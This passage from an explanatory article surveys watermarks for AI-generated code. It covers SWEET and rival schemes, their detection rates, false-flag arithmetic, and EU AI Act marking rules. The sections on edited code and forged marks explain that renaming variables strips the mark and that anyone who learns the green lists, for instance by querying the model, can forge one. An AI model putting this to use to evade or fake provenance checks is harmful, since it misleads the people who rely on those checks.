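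| GDW | 0.811 | 0.847 | 0.830 | 0.847 | 0.743 | 0.862 |

GDW led in every column, and also on MBPP+ (an extended version of MBPP) and on Java and Go problems. Across all the benchmarks, SWEET beat WLLM in eight of ten tests with sampling but lost all 13 with beam search, including three on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Lee and colleagues used only sampling, so the beam-search results limit how far their finding extends but don't contradict it. One possible reason for the different results is that beam search looks for the highest-scoring path through the whole program. WLLM adds to the score of every green token, so the search can favour paths with many of them, while SWEET adds to green tokens' scores at only a few steps. The threshold may also have hurt SWEET, because Yu and colleagues fixed it at 0.7 for every model, although the best value can vary widely between models.

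The measure has weaknesses. For Qwen2.5-Coder with sampling, the average includes watermarks that nobody would use in practice, so strong that only 8 per cent of programs passed. Also, no score in the paper is below 0.666, which is about the F1 a detector would get by flagging every program in a test with equal numbers of marked and unmarked programs. If false positives were limited to 1 per cent, a weak watermark should score far lower, so that limit may not have held throughout. The ranking is therefore more useful than the exact scores. EWD ranked above SWEET in all 13 beam-search tests and six of the ten with sampling, though one of EWD's designers, Aiwei Liu, also co-wrote the GDW paper.

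*Marking Code Without Breaking It* introduces STONE, which leaves syntax tokens unmarked regardless of their entropy. The paper reports that STONE preserves correctness and remains easy to detect in Python, C++ and Java. Yu and colleagues found STONE much weaker, and suggest that it skips so many tokens that too few are left to carry the watermark.

A separate test in July 2026 by Choi, Gao and Duan, reported in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, also found weak detection. They ran STONE on 164 Python problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, generating five programs per problem, after correcting what they considered three errors in its released code. The code used the same green list at every step and miscounted tokens in the z-score. The third correction removed the rule that kept the boost off syntax during generation, because that rule didn't match the detector, so they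 tested a variant of STONE.

That variant had an AUROC of 0.869. It caught 60.4 per cent of marked programs at a 5 per cent false positive rate and 42.8 per cent at 1 per cent. Choi and colleagues were promoting a rival scheme and did not test SWEET. Lee and colleagues give no results at a 1 per cent false positive rate, where SWEET's detection rate might also fall sharply.

*Practical and Effective Code Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a learned method called ACW. During training, ACW analyses the syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program fit together, to find components that the model could replace with equivalents. It also divides tokens between the green and red lists according to their meaning in context, whereas SWEET divides them at random. The paper reports significantly better detection than existing methods with negligible harm to the code, but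 ACW requires training, which SWEET does not.

### HeavyWater

Distortion-free watermarks avoid SWEET's trade-off between detection and quality, and *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* works out how strong they can be. Suppose the likeliest token has probability at most λ, with λ at least one half, and the vocabulary has $m$ tokens. If the detector sorts tokens into only two classes, such as green and red, the largest increase in the green share that any scheme can guarantee is

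$$\frac{m(1-\lambda)}{2(m-1)}$$

For a large vocabulary, the guaranteed increase is about $(1-\lambda)/2$. That is 25 percentage points when λ is 0.5, but only half a point when λ is 0.99, which allows one token to have probability 0.99.

HeavyWater gets past this limit by replacing the two colours with numerical scores, drawn from a distribution that occasionally produces very large values. At each step, the secret key and the preceding text select a set of scores, and the software shifts probability towards high-scoring tokens. These shifts cancel out on average. The detector adds up the scores and, unlike SWEET's, doesn't need a language model.

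In coding tests on the 2023 model Llama2-7B, HeavyWater and its two-class relative SimplexWater gave much stronger evidence than the green-list watermark at δ = 2, improving the logarithm of the p-value (the probability of such a score arising by chance) by up to 250 per cent. The main comparisons leave out SWEET, though, and they measure how far the watermark moved the text from the model's own predictions, without running the programs. They also use outputs of about 300 tokens, roughly five times the length of the functions on which Lee and colleagues tested SWEET.

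## What can the mark show about who wrote the code?

A positive SWEET result means that a file has more green tokens under a particular key than chance would explain. The most likely reason is that a model using that key wrote at least part of the file. Every user of the model gets the same mark, so the result doesn't identify the person who typed the prompt.

The mark doesn't show what a person contributed to the code. A programmer may have asked the model for the whole function, or written a first version and had the model rework it. Someone may have copied the function from a public repository without knowing that a model wrote it. A university that forbids AI tools would judge these cases differently, but the score could be equally high in all of them. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the same warning about the company's own mark, which can't distinguish writing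 from heavy editing.

A negative result is even weaker evidence of who wrote the code than a positive one. A person may have written the file, but so may a model with a different key or no watermark. The file may also be too short to test, or someone may have edited it since.

### How many flags are wrong?

Unmarked code should reach a z-score of 4 about 3 times in 100,000. That doesn't make a file with such a score 99.997 per cent certain to be machine-written, because the answer also depends on how common marked files are. If a share π of the tested files carries the mark, the share of flags that are correct is

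$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the HumanEval experiment of Lee and colleagues, SWEET caught 83.5 per cent of marked programs with false positives below 5 per cent. The table applies those rates to 1,000 files, taking the false positive rate as the full 5 per cent.

| Marked files | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
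|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 418 | 25 | 6% |
| 200 | 167 | 40 | 19% |
| 20 | 17 | 49 | 75% |

With 200 marked files, about one flag in five is wrong. If hardly anyone in a group used the model, most flags are wrong, even though the detector works as well as before.

The 5 per cent false-positive rate is uncertain. HumanEval has 164 human-written solutions, so the limit allows the detector to wrongly flag at most eight. If it flags eight, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2.5 to 9 per cent. At 9 per cent, the detector would wrongly flag 72 of the 800 unmarked files in the middle row, and 30 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

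False flags may also cluster, because the key fixes the colour of each pair of tokens, so two students who independently write the same line get the same green count for it. If a whole class solves a small exercise in much the same way, and that solution happens to have a high share of green tokens, many innocent students could score close to the cut-off together. SWEET's entropy threshold probably reduces this risk.

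Several files from one person give stronger evidence than a single file. Four functions that each have a z-score of 2 are unconvincing separately, but pooled they have a z-score of 4 if each has the same number of counted tokens. This works only if the files share little text. If a student pastes the same helper function into all four, any chance surplus of green tokens in it is counted four times without adding new evidence.

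A negative result is weak evidence that a person wrote the code. Suppose 300 of the 800 unmarked files in the same set of 1,000 came from models without a watermark, and the detector wrongly flags these at the same 5 per cent rate as human-written files. It would leave 793 files unflagged. Of those, 33 would carry the mark and 285 would come from the other models, so 40 per cent of the unflagged files would be machine-written.

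### Edited code

Programmers often change model-generated code, if only to follow a project's naming conventions. Lee and colleagues tested how renaming variables affects detection in 273 MBPP programs, choosing problems where SWEET, WLLM and EXP-EDIT had all produced code without syntax errors. They gave a growing share of the variables random names of two to five characters and repeated the test with five random seeds. All three watermarks became harder to detect. SWEET remained the easiest to detect, but its AUROC fell to about 0.8 when every variable had a new name.

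The drop occurs because SWEET relies on variable names, and a name chosen without the key is green only by chance. The name also seeds the green list for the next token, so that token is green only by chance too.

An AUROC of 0.8 is well above guessing but may be too low to justify accusing anyone. On unedited DS-1000 programs, SWEET had an AUROC of 0.815 and caught 38.4 per cent of marked programs with false positives below 5 per cent. At that detection rate, the example with 200 marked files would give 77 correct flags and 40 false ones, so one flag in three would be wrong. The other 123 marked files would be missed.

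*Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (Suresh, Ugare and colleagues, 2024) found that WLLM and a related green-list watermark also became much harder to detect in Python code after edits that left the code's behaviour unchanged.

Models often surround code with comments and explanations, which can carry a stronger watermark than the code can. In *Code Acrostic*, Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) measured how much detection depends on this text by running HumanEval on DeepSeek-Coder-1.3b, a small open model, and scoring the output with and without the comments and explanations.

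| Watermark | Detected in the full output | Detected in the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| WLLM | 24.4% | 17.1% |
| SWEET | 87.2% | 16.5% |
| EWD | 87.2% | 20.7% |
| Code Acrostic | 85.4% | 34.8% |

The number of programs SWEET detected fell from 143 of 164 to 27, so detection in this test relied mostly on the English text. SWEET marks only high-entropy tokens, so this result is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' description of comments as low-entropy.

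The 16.5 per cent is far below the 83.5 per cent that SWEET reached on StarCoder. A poorly chosen threshold may partly explain this, but Lin and colleagues don't report the value they used. They applied the same z-score cut-off to every method but give no false positive rates for these figures, which makes the detection rates hard to compare with those in other papers.

Lin and colleagues' own method, Code Acrostic, uses a list prepared in advance to choose which positions to mark. They measured how varied the successors of each token were in a collection of text. Tokens with varied successors go on a secret "cue list". Their printed formula selects the tokens with the least varied successors, which contradicts their description and is probably a misprint. During generation, the software boosts green tokens only directly after a cue, and the detector counts only those positions. Detection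 therefore needs the key and the cue list, but not the prompt or a language model.

Code Acrostic had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.692 for SWEET. Its pass@1 was 51.2, compared with 54.9 for SWEET and 53.1 for the unmarked model. SWEET solved only six more of the 164 problems than Code Acrostic and three more than the unmarked model, so the differences in pass@1 could easily be due to chance.

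Code Acrostic was the most detectable method after the natural language was removed, but it still missed nearly two thirds of the programs. Lin and colleagues didn't test renamed variables, so their results don't show whether a cue list would help with the kind of edit that weakened SWEET.

### Forged marks

Anyone who knows the green lists can write code that passes SWEET's test without using the model. Lee and colleagues warn that if the mechanism leaks, a malicious user could produce harmful text bearing a particular model's mark. A company could then appear to be the source of malware that its model did not generate. Lee and colleagues advise users to keep the details secret, especially the key of the hash function that divides the green and red lists.

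Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could work out the secret green-list rules by querying the model, because each list depends only on the previous token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had suggested basing each list on several previous tokens, which would make this harder. But changing one token would then alter the lists for several tokens after it, so ordinary edits would damage the mark more.

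Secrecy also restricts who can check a result. If the operator gives a school the complete detector, the school can forge the mark. If the operator instead keeps the detector and runs the checks itself, a student accused of using the model can't repeat the count and has to trust the operator's answer.

### Marks that carry a message

SWEET's mark is either present or absent. Some other watermarks also carry a message, such as a number that identifies a vendor or a customer's account. One way is to include the message in the seed for the green lists, so that each message has its own lists. The detector scores the text under each possible message and reports the one with the highest score.

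CodeIP, which Guan and colleagues published in 2024, carries a message of this kind. It uses a syntax engine and a predictor of token types to fit the mark to the grammar of the code. MCGMark, also from 2024, is designed to trace malicious code. SynMark, a code watermark from October 2026, also carries a message.

A watermark could be much more useful to an investigator if it carried a message, such as an account number, that gave a specific lead. Learning only that malware came from a model with millions of users narrows the search very little.

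Encoding a message in the mark raises the risk of a false match, because unmarked text could score highly by chance for any of the possible messages. With a single key, a z-score cut-off of about 2.3 keeps false positives to 1 per cent. If the message can identify any of a million accounts, the cut-off has to rise to about 5.6 to keep the overall false-positive rate at 1 per cent. Since z grows with the square root of the length, a program with the same share of green tokens would have to be nearly six times as long to reach the higher cut-off. These figures are based on a normal distribution of scores, which is only a rough guide for short programs.

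An account number still doesn't establish who wrote the code or who later used it. Several people may share the account, a thief may have used it, or its owner may have given the code to someone who used it for a different purpose. Operators could also trace code without embedding a message in it by storing everything their models write and searching the records, but they would then have to protect their customers' code.

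### Watermarks in use in 2026

A watermark appears only in code from models whose operators apply it. SWEET works in the software that picks each token, so people who run a downloaded model can choose whether to use it. A school or an employer therefore can't use a detector for one company's model to determine whether a programmer used AI at all.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its future Claude models would watermark their text. The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024. In the published method, the software draws several candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities, then picks one through a knockout tournament using scores derived from a secret key. When one token is nearly certain, the candidates are almost always the same, so SynthID-Text has almost no effect on the choice and doesn't need an entropy threshold.

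For the same reason, code generally carries less of the mark than other text, as Anthropic acknowledges. The mark can still appear where the choice of words is arbitrary, such as in comments. Anthropic also warns that detection works poorly on small samples, and it gives no detection rates for code. A short function without comments probably carries too little of the mark to detect, which would be consistent with what Lin and colleagues found with other watermarks.

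According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the text watermark covered 19 Claude models by December 2026. It applies worldwide, including to Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The mark contains nothing about the user, so no one can use it to trace malicious code to an account. Detection is in private preview, open to eligible bodies such as regulators, law enforcement, independent researchers and educational organisations, and to some companies that have to check their own output. The listed groups don't include programmers who want to contest a result.

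Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way and to make them detectable. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, or on 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drew up with the Commission's AI Office. The Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July.

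The European Commission (2025) published the first draft of the code of practice in December 2025, before all the details were settled. The final version followed on 10 June 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), it requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Even if that rule covered code, most of the functions in Lee and colleagues' main benchmarks would be too short to require a watermark.

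In its guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) excluded source code, scripts, database queries and configuration files from Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. The duty exists to protect people from deception, and the Commission reasons that source code is meant for a computer to interpret or execute. The exclusion can extend to comments that form an integral part of the code. The law firm William Fry expects the duty to still apply to separate documentation and explanations.

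A chatbot's answer to a programming question can therefore contain a function, which the law doesn't require the provider to mark, and a long explanation, which it does. A programmer who copies only the function into a project leaves behind the part that must be marked. Anthropic's watermark goes further than the law, since it also applies to code wherever the model has a choice of tokens.

The rules also do little to establish who wrote a piece of homework. The European Commission cites students using AI for homework as an example of personal use, which the Act's labelling duties don't cover. It adds that the marking duty concerns the artificial origin of content and how it was made, not who created it.

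Open-source AI systems must also comply with Article 50. The European Commission exempts developers who release only a component, such as a model that others can build into their own systems, but encourages them to add marking to the model anyway.

Lee and colleagues released SWEET's software publicly, but their paper reports only benchmark experiments and mentions no product or service that uses it. The European Commission wants tools for detecting marked text, ideally ones that run on a person's own device. Few devices could run the large code model that SWEET's detector needs, although the small entropy classifier of Gu and colleagues might make local detection practical.
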